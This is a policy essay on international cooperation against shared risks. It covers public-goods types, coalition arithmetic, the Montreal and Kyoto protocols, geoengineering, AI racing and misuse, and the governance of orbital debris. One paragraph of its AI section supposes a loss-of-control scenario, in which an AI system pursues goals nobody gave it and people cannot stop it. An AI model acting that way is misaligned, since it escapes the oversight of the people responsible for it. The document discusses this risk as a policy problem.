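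The most workable safeguard is probably to separate inspection from punishment. IAEA inspectors can report a violation, but they have no police and can't impose sanctions. An AI inspectorate with the same limits would be hard to turn into a tyranny. It also couldn't stop a project that a powerful government wanted to continue, so it would be weaker than the authority that Caplan fears and that some supporters of an agency want.

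Tyranny is still a danger if no authority is created, though. If superintelligence is possible, the first company or government to control it might gain more power over everyone else than any agency would have. Caplan's argument applies to concentrated power in general, and an agency that prevented such a monopoly could make power less concentrated.

### If the risk were proved severe

Suppose researchers proved that building superintelligence with known methods carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that an agency could halve that chance. The agency would save about 400 million lives on average. Delay would have to kill 40 million people a year for a decade to do as much harm, when about 60 million now die each year from all causes. The argument that delay does too much harm would therefore fail. Capture would matter more, because a regulator controlled by the industry might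 approve the project it was set up to stop, but this would be a reason to design the agency carefully rather than to do without one.

The argument from accountability would be much weaker. Everyone would share the danger, so people outside the US and China would have a stronger claim to a say in how it was handled. Voters could approve a treaty limited to what the researchers had proved, though voters could still reasonably object if the agency moved on to other matters. Trump's condition would still apply, since American restraint would do little good if China carried on. Resilience would not help in a disaster that left no survivors, but it would still be the best policy for weaker models that had already spread.

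The fear of concentrated power would remain, and might grow, because governments and voters would be more willing to give an agency whatever it asked for. On Caplan's guesses, replacing many countries with a single state would add almost 25 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny, while halving a 10 percent risk of extinction would reduce that risk by only five points. Anyone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be about as bad as extinction should therefore reject a world state even in these circumstances, but could accept an agency that added less than five points to the chance of tyranny.

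## Which risks need every major country to take part

How much authority an international body needs depends partly on how many countries have to cooperate. If one country can protect everybody, there is little to enforce. If a single careless country can undo everyone else's work, a body that can't influence that country will fail, however well it is run.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes five kinds of global public good, which need quite different institutions. A global public good, such as clean air, benefits people in every country, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. Because no country can be kept from benefiting, countries are tempted to free ride.

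### From asteroids to technical standards

Defence against asteroids needs only one successful effort, because a spacecraft that knocks an asteroid off course saves everyone. In 2022 NASA shifted a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a probe into it. A country that can do this would gain more than it spends, so it has a reason to act alone. But the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of *Why Cooperate?* that the world tends to get too little of such goods, because each capable government would rather another one paid. An agreement to share costs and tracking data would probably be enough, though it should also settle who decides, since a failed attempt could move the point of impact from one country to another.

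Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least to fight it. By the late 1960s, rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home but still had to vaccinate people in case it came back. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. Its teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, which worked even where they couldn't reach the whole population. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, a third of it from abroad, and rich countries soon recovered their share because they could stop vaccinating.

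If each of 190 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of eliminating a disease, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 15 percent. Threats don't help much, because the countries with the last cases usually want to eliminate the disease but lack money, staff or peace. An institution trying to eradicate a disease therefore needs a budget and people who can work in a failing state.

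Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an aggregate effort, meaning that the result depends on the combined cuts of all countries. Anomaly notes that a treaty can do without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to affect the climate, but needs most of the large emitters. Free riding is a serious problem, so a treaty has to specify how much states must cut and give them a reason to do it. Orbital debris is a similar problem.

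A ban on nuclear testing is a case of mutual restraint. Stopping tests saves money, but a state that stops gives up the chance to improve its weapons while a rival may keep testing. Only states that could test need to take part, at least at first. They need a clear rule and a way to detect cheating.

Technical standards need only coordination, because each country wants to use whatever the others use. The telegraph union needed a conference and a small office, but hardly any enforcement. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) argues that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but coordinate relatively easily.

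Many real cases fall between these types. In "weaker-link" goods the smallest contribution counts most, and in "better-shot" goods the largest does, but the other contributions still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses both kinds and finds that they too call for different institutions.

### Ten states and a treaty

Suppose ten identical states could each give up a harmful activity. A state that gives it up loses 4.5 units but provides a benefit of 1 unit to every state, including itself. A state that gives it up alone has a net loss of 3.5 units, so none does. If all ten give it up, each has a net gain of 5.5 units, for a total of 55.

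Now suppose some of them form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. Four members wouldn't act, since each would give up 4.5 to receive 4. Five members would each gain 0.5. None of the five wants to leave, because the other four would then stop acting and it would get nothing. Outsiders don't want to join, because each already gains 5 for doing nothing and would gain only 1.5 as a sixth member. The coalition therefore stays at five. The total gain is 27.5, half of what was possible, and the outsiders get most of it.

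In this model, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. Large voluntary coalitions therefore form when there is little to gain from them. If restraint cost 8.5, for example, nine states would join, but even full cooperation would leave each state only 1.5 better off. Barrett (1999) argues more generally that when states can gain by free riding and have no authority above them, they may be unable to sustain the best outcome.

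A treaty can change the incentives. Suppose the members restrict trade with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 0.5 for every member.

| States already in | Outsider's gain with no penalty | Outsider's gain with the penalty | Its gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Once eight of the ten states have joined, the other two gain by joining too. With only five or six members, outsiders would still rather stay out, so the treaty might never reach eight. Delaying the treaty's effect until eight states have ratified it solves this problem, because states then risk nothing by ratifying early. Together, the penalty and this clause turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, where each state wants to do what most of the others do.

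The example leaves out what the trade restrictions cost the members themselves. If they cost a lot, outsiders may not believe the threat.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Their stability lets them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. According to NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, cloud particles over Antarctica help this chlorine, and bromine from related chemicals, destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the layer was opening over Antarctica every spring.

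The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs and then halve them by the end of the century. It also froze halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

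The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from these states, and later had to stop selling them the chemicals and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that exported these refrigerators would lose more of its market each time another customer joined. Members could exempt a non-member that showed it was following the treaty's rules, so a country could avoid the restrictions either by joining or by complying from outside.

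Trade restrictions alone would have been hard on poorer countries, and China and India stayed out until richer states agreed in 1990 to pay. In the example, suppose nine states have joined and the tenth is poor, so restraint would cost it 7 instead of 4.5. It would gain 3 by joining and 4.5 by staying out. But its restraint is worth 9 to the other members, so they could pay it 2 to join and everyone would be better off.

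The Multilateral Fund makes such payments. An executive committee runs it, and three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

Three expert panels also regularly advise the parties, one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries concerned, who could tell governments which uses of CFCs already had a replacement.

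This advice mattered because the 1987 cuts were too small to let the ozone layer recover. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production altogether, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. The parties can speed up the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers through a decision that binds them all, without new ratification, but adding new chemicals requires an amendment. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. WMO counts 164 parties to the Kigali amendment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

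Every state has ratified the original protocol. The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases already in the atmosphere last for decades. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

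The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA still considers the recovery on track. It quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

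The treaty does have a loophole for CFCs and similar substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions are much larger than that and are delaying recovery by about seven years. The parties are also still arguing over illegal trade, and they failed to agree on new measures against it at their November meeting.

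### Kyoto and the question of cheap substitutes

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for 38 of the wealthiest countries and none for the rest. Barrett argues that this gave more than 150 countries an incentive to free ride, and gave the wealthy ones no assurance that their own efforts would solve the problem. The protocol imposed no trade penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could avoid them by not taking part in that period. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, partly because heavy industry had collapsed in the former communist states, but world emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

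Anomaly thinks Barrett's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. He thinks the main reason is cost, since fossil fuels, unlike CFCs, had no effective and fairly cheap substitutes at the time. More expensive energy would also have hurt poor people most, and energy companies in countries such as the US and Australia stood to lose much of their business.

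Whether a country will act on a shared risk without the others clearly depends a good deal on cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the CFC controls would benefit Americans by many times what they cost, even if no other country took part. A country that expects to gain that much from its own controls has no reason to free ride on those of other countries.

But cheap substitutes alone would not have brought in every state. In the example, suppose the cost of restraint falls from 4.5 to 1.5. Without a penalty, the stable coalition shrinks to two, since a third member would gain 1.5 by joining and 2 by staying out. With the trade penalty of 0.5 per member, the third state would gain only 1 by staying out, so it joins, and so do all the others. The penalty now starts to work once there are two members instead of eight, and two would restrain themselves even without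 it. In this model, the trade restrictions brought about the universal participation that cheap substitutes had made possible.

The substitutes were also partly a result of the treaty. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no good replacements, and chemical companies had more reason to develop them once they knew governments would close the market for CFCs.

It is less clear whether trade restrictions could have made Kyoto work. Refrigerators and spray cans are a small part of world trade, while almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. Restrictions broad enough to change a large economy's behaviour would have hurt the members badly too, and other countries might have retaliated. The Montreal design is therefore a good model for risks that come from a few products with tolerable substitutes, but it may not work for risks tied to the whole economy.

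### When one state can act for everyone

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is for aircraft to spray fine particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. By some estimates a programme would cost a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of governments could afford.

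Geoengineering is a single-best-effort project, like asteroid defence, meaning that one country's effort could be enough. But while everyone wants an asteroid to miss, countries would disagree about how much cooling they want. Suppose one state wants 0.2 degrees, another 0.5, and a third, which suffers from extreme heat, 1.5. The third state can spray enough to get 1.5 degrees, and the others then get 1.5 as well and can't easily undo it. Economists call this the "free driver" problem, because one state may do too much at others' expense. If that state later stopped suddenly, the warming that the spraying had masked would return within a few years, which could be worse than never having started.

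The particles could also change rainfall, and they would provide more of the surfaces on which chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA says the 2026 ozone assessment covers these effects, so a panel that governments set up to study one technology now also advises them about another.

An institution for geoengineering would have to decide who may start, how much they may do and who compensates those harmed. Its success would depend far more on whether the few countries that wanted to act alone accepted its decisions than on whether most countries joined.

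### Is AI a commons problem?

AI isn't a commons in the strict sense, because a model's owner can refuse to let others use it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that checking compliance with AI rules will probably require cooperation, because the hardware supply chain is global. Like cross-border harm, this is a good reason for states to work together, but it doesn't make AI a commons like the high seas.

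Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, and Ho and colleagues note that it may be underfunded for that reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes this public-goods problem from racing between developers. It also points out that even a company that wants to be careful can't credibly promise to stay careful unless someone outside can enforce the promise. The kind of cooperation that would help depends on the danger being addressed.

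**Misuse** means deliberately using AI to do harm. Much of it, such as fraud, is a matter for the police. But if a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, any country that let the model circulate would expose everybody. If each developer of such models had a 5 percent chance each year of letting one get out, the chance that at least one did would be 14 percent a year with three developers and 79 percent with thirty. At first only a few countries would have to take part, but the number would grow as training got cheaper.

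The smallpox campaign is probably a better model for preventing pandemics than trade penalties are, because few governments want a pandemic and many would need money and trained staff more than threats. Defences don't need every major country to take part, since a software patch or a vaccine developed in one country can protect people in all the others if somebody pays to distribute it.

**Accidents** are failures of systems that people are using as intended. If an AI dispatcher sends ambulances to the wrong addresses, the country that installed it suffers most, so its own regulator has a reason to act. Other countries can mainly help by sharing what they learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety work gives a developer very little competitive advantage, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus collaborating on aviation safety.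 Its examples are risk evaluations, standards for managing risk and some methods of verification. This work is mostly coordination, which a network of national testing institutes could do, and a country that stayed out would mainly harm itself.

**Racing** makes the other dangers more likely, and it calls for mutual restraint among the leading countries. Because the US and China together have most of the world's large AI supercomputers, an agreement between them might cover most of the race for now.

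The kind of agreement needed depends on how likely the two governments think a catastrophe is. Suppose each values a joint halt at 6, sole possession of superintelligence at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, the expected value of going ahead while its rival waits is 7.8. That is more than the 6 from a halt, so it would cheat unless penalties deterred it. At 5 percent, the expected value falls to 4.5, so the government would rather wait as long as its rival does. It would then need assurance that the rival is waiting, and inspections might be enough. With these invented values, the threshold between the two cases is about 3.6 percent. A scientific panel with no power to give orders could therefore matter a lot if its evidence moved a government's estimate across that threshold.

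**Loss of control** would mean that an AI system pursued goals nobody gave it and people could not stop it. If such a system could spread across the world, one project anywhere would be enough, so this too is a weakest-link problem. The last country to eliminate smallpox was poor and at war, but the last holdout against a halt on superintelligence might be the most powerful country in the world, convinced that it alone could build the system safely. The risk to everyone would depend on the most confident actor, as it would with geoengineering.

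This is the AI danger for which inspections and penalties covering every capable country make the most sense. At least at first, that would be far fewer than all countries. If Scher and colleagues are right that a halt by the US and China alone would hold for a couple of years, those two could gain some time, but a longer halt would have to include whichever countries became capable next.

Finding a reliable way to control very capable AI would be a single best effort, since one laboratory could discover the method and publish it. Every developer would then have to use it. If the method had almost no drawbacks, most would adopt it willingly. The ban on imports from uncertified countries that Trager and colleagues propose might bring in the rest, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. If the method made models much slower or weaker, developers would again have a reason to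 free ride.

A halt would be easier to agree on if there were a substitute for superintelligence. Narrower systems might provide most of what governments want from it, such as new medicines and cheaper energy, without the same danger. But they are unlikely to satisfy a government that wants military superiority over a rival that has a more general system.

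## Whether voluntary rules can protect Earth's orbits from debris

Orbital debris is a good test of what states can achieve with guidelines, because they have relied on little else to limit it. Space agencies agreed in 2002 on guidelines for avoiding leaving debris in orbit and have kept refining them since, but no international body can enforce them.

### Why small fragments destroy satellites

A satellite in low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) travels at about 7.5 kilometres per second. When two objects collide there, their relative speed is often around 10 kilometres per second, and the energy of the collision grows with the square of that speed. A solid aluminium ball one centimetre wide weighs only 1.4 grams, but at 10 kilometres per second it has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 43 kilometres per hour, concentrated on one small spot. According to eoPortal's *Orbital Debris*,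 debris larger than 1 centimetre could disable a working satellite, and debris larger than about 10 centimetres can destroy one and create a cloud of new fragments.

Radar can track the larger pieces of debris, so operators can usually steer around them. Shields can stop some of the smallest. Most pieces between 1 and 10 centimetres are too small to track reliably and too heavy for shields to stop. But NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) ranks millimetre-sized debris as the greatest risk of a mission-ending puncture in low orbit, presumably because there is so much of it.

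How long debris stays up depends mainly on altitude. The thin upper atmosphere slows an object until it falls and, if it is small, burns up. Below about 600 kilometres this usually takes a few years. At 800 kilometres it can take a century or more, and above 1,000 kilometres it often takes a thousand years. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, will in practice never fall, so operators are supposed to retire them to a higher "graveyard" orbit.

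### The collision cascade

Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, two NASA scientists, warned in 1978 that collisions could eventually produce debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. They thought a belt of debris could begin to form before 2000. Their argument depends on the fact that doubling the number of objects in orbit roughly quadruples the number of collisions but only doubles the number of objects that fall out of orbit each year.

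Suppose 10,000 objects share a band of orbits, 1 percent of them fall into the atmosphere each year, and one collision every ten years leaves 1,500 fragments. Collisions then add an average of 150 objects a year while 100 fall, so the population grows even if nobody launches anything. With 5,000 objects, there would be a quarter as many collisions, adding about 38 objects a year while 50 fell, and the band would slowly clear. If *d* is the share that falls each year and collisions add *cN*² fragments a year, where *N* is the number of objects, the population grows without new launches when *N* is greater than *d*/*c*, which is about 6,700 in this example.

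The example treats all objects as equally dangerous, although most fragments are too light to shatter a large satellite. It also shows that a cascade is slow. The population barely grows just above the threshold, and even at 10,000 objects it grows by only half a percent a year at first. The "Kessler syndrome" would probably take decades or centuries, rather than closing space within days as people sometimes imagine.

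Two events produced much of the debris so far. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, in a missile test at an altitude of about 860 kilometres, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, about 790 kilometres above Siberia, adding roughly 2,300 more. Public forecasts had predicted that the two would miss each other by over 500 metres. In 2025, fragments of all three satellites were still passing close to working spacecraft.

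By contrast, Russia destroyed its satellite Cosmos 1408 at an altitude below 500 kilometres in a 2021 missile test, and much of the debris fell from orbit the following year. The test still endangered the International Space Station's crew, which included Russians.

### What is in orbit now

According to figures the European Space Agency updated on 2 November (ESA, 2026), about 15,800 working satellites and 3,800 dead ones are in orbit. Surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects, and everything in orbit weighs more than 17,500 tonnes in total. Using a statistical model, ESA estimates that there are 68,450 objects larger than 10 centimetres, so the networks probably miss about a third of the objects that could destroy a satellite outright. It also estimates that there are 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 centimetres and 230 million between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre.

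In its annual environment report, ESA (2026) counts more than 300 launches and 4,000 new payloads in 2025. It also simulated the next 200 years a hundred times under each of two scenarios. In the first, all launches stop. Explosions of old spacecraft tail off and end after 18 years, but collisions still increase the debris in low orbit. In the second, present behaviour continues, and the long-term risk is four times what ESA regards as a first target for a sustainable environment.

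ESA admits that any such target is subjective. It chose the risk that launch traffic in 2014, before the large constellations, would have produced if operators had disposed of 90 percent of their spacecraft. The simulations start from conditions in January 2025, and ESA plans to update them. But the case with no further launches doesn't depend on the target or on any guess about how many satellites companies will launch.

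The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), in which 13 space agencies pool their research, reached similar conclusions in a 2026 report. According to Sustainability Magazine's *UK Space Agency* (2026), it found that debris may double in less than 50 years if launches continue at the present rate, and would keep increasing even if launches stopped.

Most of the danger comes from objects already in orbit that no longer work. In ESA's risk index, which combines an object's chance of a catastrophic collision with the harm its fragments would do, spent rocket stages account for 65 percent of the total and dead satellites for 30 percent. Rules about future satellites therefore can't solve the problem by themselves.

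### Why operators launch too many satellites

Most of the collision risk that a satellite adds can fall on other owners, which makes it an externality. Suppose 10,000 satellites worth $10 million each share a band, and one more would raise every other satellite's yearly chance of destruction by one in a million. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, of which a company that owns 100 of the satellites bears $1,000. If the new satellite would earn $50,000 a year, the company will launch it, although everyone together would be better off if it didn't.

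A company with 6,000 of the satellites would bear $60,000 of the damage and would hold back. Operators of giant constellations therefore have some reason to be careful, at least in the orbital bands they dominate. But they may care less about their rivals' satellites, and they earn nothing from a satellite after it retires, which is when they should be paying to bring it down.

In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) estimated how much this costs. They combined a model of satellites and debris with a model of companies that keep launching as long as a satellite is profitable, and fitted both to data up to 2017. They calculated the launch rates that would make the industry most valuable in the long run, and the yearly fee per satellite that would lead companies to choose those rates.

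The fee would start at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rise by roughly 14 percent a year to about $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, an average satellite earned about $2.1 million in profit in 2015. The industry's long-run value would rise from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion, a gain equivalent to about $120 billion a year. Delaying the fee until 2025 would reduce the industry's 2040 value by about $300 billion, and delaying it until 2035 would reduce that value by about $700 billion.

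Removing debris helped little in the model. Removing half of all debris every year, even for free, would recover at most 9.5 percent of the value lost to overcrowding, and it could make the losses about 3 percent worse. If companies will accept a 0.1 percent yearly risk of losing a satellite, they will respond to safer orbits by launching more satellites until the risk is back at 0.1 percent.

That seems to contradict ESA, which wrote in an earlier edition of its report that active removal is required to stop the chain reaction from escalating (ESA (2025)). The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Rao and colleagues assumed that a runaway cascade, the main thing removal is meant to prevent, can't happen. Their result is a good reason not to rely on removal alone while anyone can launch freely, but it doesn't justify leaving the old rocket stages in orbit.

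The dollar amounts are much less certain than the direction. Rao and colleagues describe them as order-of-magnitude estimates, use data from before the large constellations, and think the fee is probably too high for small satellites. David's *Report Crowded Orbits A Call to Action on Space Debris* cites a forecast for the World Economic Forum that puts the direct cost of debris at up to $42.3 billion over the next decade, or about $4 billion a year. That forecast covers less than the value lost to overcrowding, but the gap is still a reason for caution about the $120 billion.

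Each country could collect the fee from its own operators and keep the money, provided that all charged the same rate. Pacific island states similarly lease tuna-fishing rights in their own waters above a common minimum price. As in the ten-state coalition example, a country that charged nothing would still benefit from the safer orbits, and might attract satellite companies as well. Participating countries could reduce this problem by charging any operator that sells services on their territory, wherever it is based. That wouldn't apply to military satellites, though, and in 2018 more than a fifth of satellites had acknowledged military users.

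### The present rules

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 doesn't mention debris. It forbids states to claim territory in space, and requires them to show "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. Under Article VI, each state must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space. Turnock (2026), in *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability*, points out that this is why there is no international space regulator and why agreed principles take effect through national licences.

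The Liability Convention of 1972 treats damage on the ground differently from damage in orbit. If a satellite falls on a house or hits an aircraft, the state that launched it must pay, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. When one satellite hits another in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault, and the convention doesn't define fault.

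The 2009 collision between Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33 shows how hard it is to prove fault under the Liability Convention. Cosmos 2251 was dead and couldn't maneuver. Iridium 33 could, but no law required its operator to move it, and the forecasts had given the operator no special reason to. Neither government brought a claim under the convention. When a small fragment causes the damage, the victim may not even know which country is responsible. The threat of paying compensation therefore gives operators little reason to be careful in orbit.

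The ITU, the former telegraph union, has the strongest international role. Governments register the frequencies and orbital positions their satellites will use, and a newcomer must coordinate with earlier users whose signals it might disturb. In geostationary orbit this amounts to allocating slots, some of which the members have reserved for latecomers. The rules work fairly well because interference spoils both operators' signals. But the ITU checks for radio interference, not collisions, so a constellation can meet its filing requirements without a credible plan for its dead satellites.

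The rest is guidance. The IADC first published its guidelines in 2002, and the current version is the fourth revision (IADC (2025)). Under these guidelines, operators should release as little debris as possible, prevent explosions by emptying fuel tanks and batteries at the end of a mission, and avoid collisions. Spacecraft should leave low orbit as soon as practicable after their missions, and within 25 years at most. COPUOS, the UN's space committee, based its own 2007 guidelines on the IADC's. In 2019 it added 21 guidelines on long-term sustainability, which also cover topics such as registering objects and sharing contact details.

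Some national rules are now stricter than the guidelines. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cut the time limit for leaving orbit from 25 years to five for satellites that end their missions in low orbit and then fall uncontrolled. Britain and France also include debris requirements in their licensing. ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023 and also required a retired spacecraft's total chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre to stay below one in a thousand.

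### Who must move, and who may clean up

If two working satellites are on course to collide, no rule determines which of them has to move. Their operators have to contact each other and agree, and if both move without coordinating, they may make things worse. At a COPUOS symposium in April 2026, the law professor Guoyu Wang proposed a "space right of way" based on six principles, which IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026) summarises. Three of them are that whoever creates the risk should bear the burden of avoiding it, that missions serving the public should have priority, and that the satellite that can move more cheaply should do so. Wang thinks the principles would also give courts a standard for fault.

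The three principles would settle some cases easily. If a company sends a new satellite with a full tank into the path of an old weather satellite that is almost out of fuel, the company should move under all three. But if a government moves its weather satellite into a band that a commercial constellation already uses, the principles conflict. The government created the risk, but its satellite serves the public and has less fuel to spare. Somebody would have to rank the principles, and the operators might have only a day or two to act. A cruder rule that everyone knew in advance could be more useful than a fairer one that required legal advice to apply.

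The law on defunct spacecraft and rocket stages is clearer, but it makes cleanup harder. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps control of the objects it has registered, and their ownership doesn't change when they stop working. Space law has no equivalent of the salvage law that applies at sea. Anyone who wants to remove a dead Soviet rocket stage therefore needs Russia's permission, and if the stage breaks up during the attempt, the country that sent the removal craft may be liable. Russia also has a reason to refuse, because a spacecraft that can seize a dead satellite might be able to seize a working one.

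This matters more because the worst wrecks don't belong to the countries most eager to remove them. ESA finds a concentration of risk at an altitude of around 850 kilometres, where the Soviet Union and Russia left many heavy rocket stages. Japan has detailed licensing rules for spacecraft that service or remove others, and its space agency is working with a Japanese start-up on a removal demonstration. Such projects can show that the technology works, but they don't give anyone the right to use it on another country's property.

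### An agency, a treaty or a fund

Some space lawyers want an agency modelled on ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. *The Need for an Integrated Regulatory Regime for Aviation and Space* (2011), edited by Ram Jakhu, Tommaso Sgobba and Paul Stephen Dempsey, considers whether ICAO itself could take on the job. An agency could set a right-of-way rule, require operators to share their positions and perhaps limit the number of satellites in each band. But its rules would be harder to enforce than aviation standards, because a country can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, while a satellite crosses dozens of countries every day without needing their permission. The agency would also have trouble directing military satellites.

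Others, including Imogen Napper and colleagues in a 2023 letter to *Science*, want a legally binding treaty to protect Earth's orbits, so that governments don't repeat the mistakes they made on the high seas. A treaty could make disposal compulsory and ban tests that leave long-lived debris. But the right standard keeps changing, and treaties are hard to amend. If states had written the 25-year limit into a treaty in 2002, they would probably still be trying to amend it, while the FCC could shorten its limit to five years by changing its own rules.

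A removal fund is a more limited idea, aimed at the objects that cause most of the risk. On the fee path that Rao and colleagues calculated, operators would pay about $33,000 per satellite in 2026, raising roughly $520 million from today's 15,800 working satellites. ESA's first contract for a removal mission, in 2020, was worth €86 million for a single object. At that price the fund could pay for about five removals a year. Removing all the dead satellites would take centuries, but removing the 50 most dangerous objects would take about ten years. NASA modelling from around 2010 suggested that five well-chosen removals a year, along with good disposal of new spacecraft, might be enough to stabilise low orbit. That was before the large constellations, so five is probably too few now.

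A cleanup fund would have today's operators pay to remove debris left by the Soviet Union. That is unfair, but a company whose satellites are in danger may still prefer it to waiting for Russia to pay. The ozone fund also works partly because richer countries benefit from the reductions they pay for elsewhere. Russia's consent might be harder to get than the money, but a fund could offer to pay Russia for it.

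### The case for licences and shared tracking

Opponents of a new body can point out that only a few countries license most of the world's satellites, so their regulators can change a great deal without waiting for other countries. The FCC applies its debris rules to foreign operators that want to serve American customers. In 2023 it fined the television company DISH $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite well short of the graveyard orbit it had promised. The fine was small for DISH, but no international body has ever fined anyone for debris.

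Holger Krag of ESA doubts that a lack of rules is the problem. He told the April symposium that operators still suffer about ten explosive break-ups a year and fail to dispose of a dozen spacecraft, although most spacefaring countries already regulate both. He blames immature technology. ESA therefore wants to show that removal works, so that regulators can make it mandatory whenever an operator's own disposal fails. His argument is mostly that the technology should come before the rule, which would still be needed because nobody would otherwise pay for removal.

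Better tracking would help even without new law. The US is developing a Traffic Coordination System for Space, which offers basic tracking data and safety services to American and foreign operators. It began opening accounts for other governments in 2026. Companies have also written their own rules. In May 2026 Amazon, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX signed an expanded set of best practices for avoiding collisions and managing debris, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Industry Leaders Unveil Expanded Orbital Safety Standards* (2026). These companies run or plan some of the largest constellations, and collisions could destroy their own satellites.

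But a national regulator judges one application at a time, and nobody adds up the results. Suppose a company runs 10,000 satellites and replaces each after five years, so that 2,000 retire annually. If 90 percent of the disposals work, the company leaves 200 dead satellites in orbit each year. If 99 percent work, which Turnock says is close to what recent technical work expects of large constellations, it leaves 20, and a regulator could reasonably approve that. But if ten countries each approve one such constellation, the total is again 200 a year. At 550 kilometres most of them would fall out of orbit within several years, but at 1,200 kilometres 10,000 would accumulate in half a century.

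Turnock argues that the rules could fail to protect the orbits even if every operator complied, because they apply to individual spacecraft while the danger comes from all of them together. He wants governments to first define a sustainable orbital environment and then adjust the rules to maintain it. The UK Space Agency (2026), which chaired the IADC until April, says the committee is already developing indicators for this. Turning an indicator into a limit would be much more contentious, because someone would have to divide the limit among countries. The United States already has thousands of satellites in orbit, while the Secure World Foundation warns that crowding can do the most harm to countries still developing their space programmes. Those countries would probably ask for a reserved share, as they did with geostationary slots.

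### COPUOS in 2025 and 2026

The natural place for such a negotiation is COPUOS, which takes every decision by consensus. It had 24 members when it became a permanent committee in 1959, and it now has 110. In 2025 it set up an expert group on space situational awareness (knowing where objects are and where they are going). The Office of Space Commerce's *SSA Coordination in Focus at 69th Session of UN COPUOS* describes the group's draft recommendations, which would encourage operators to share their contact details with tracking systems, and to share their satellites' positions "on a voluntary and mutually accepted basis".

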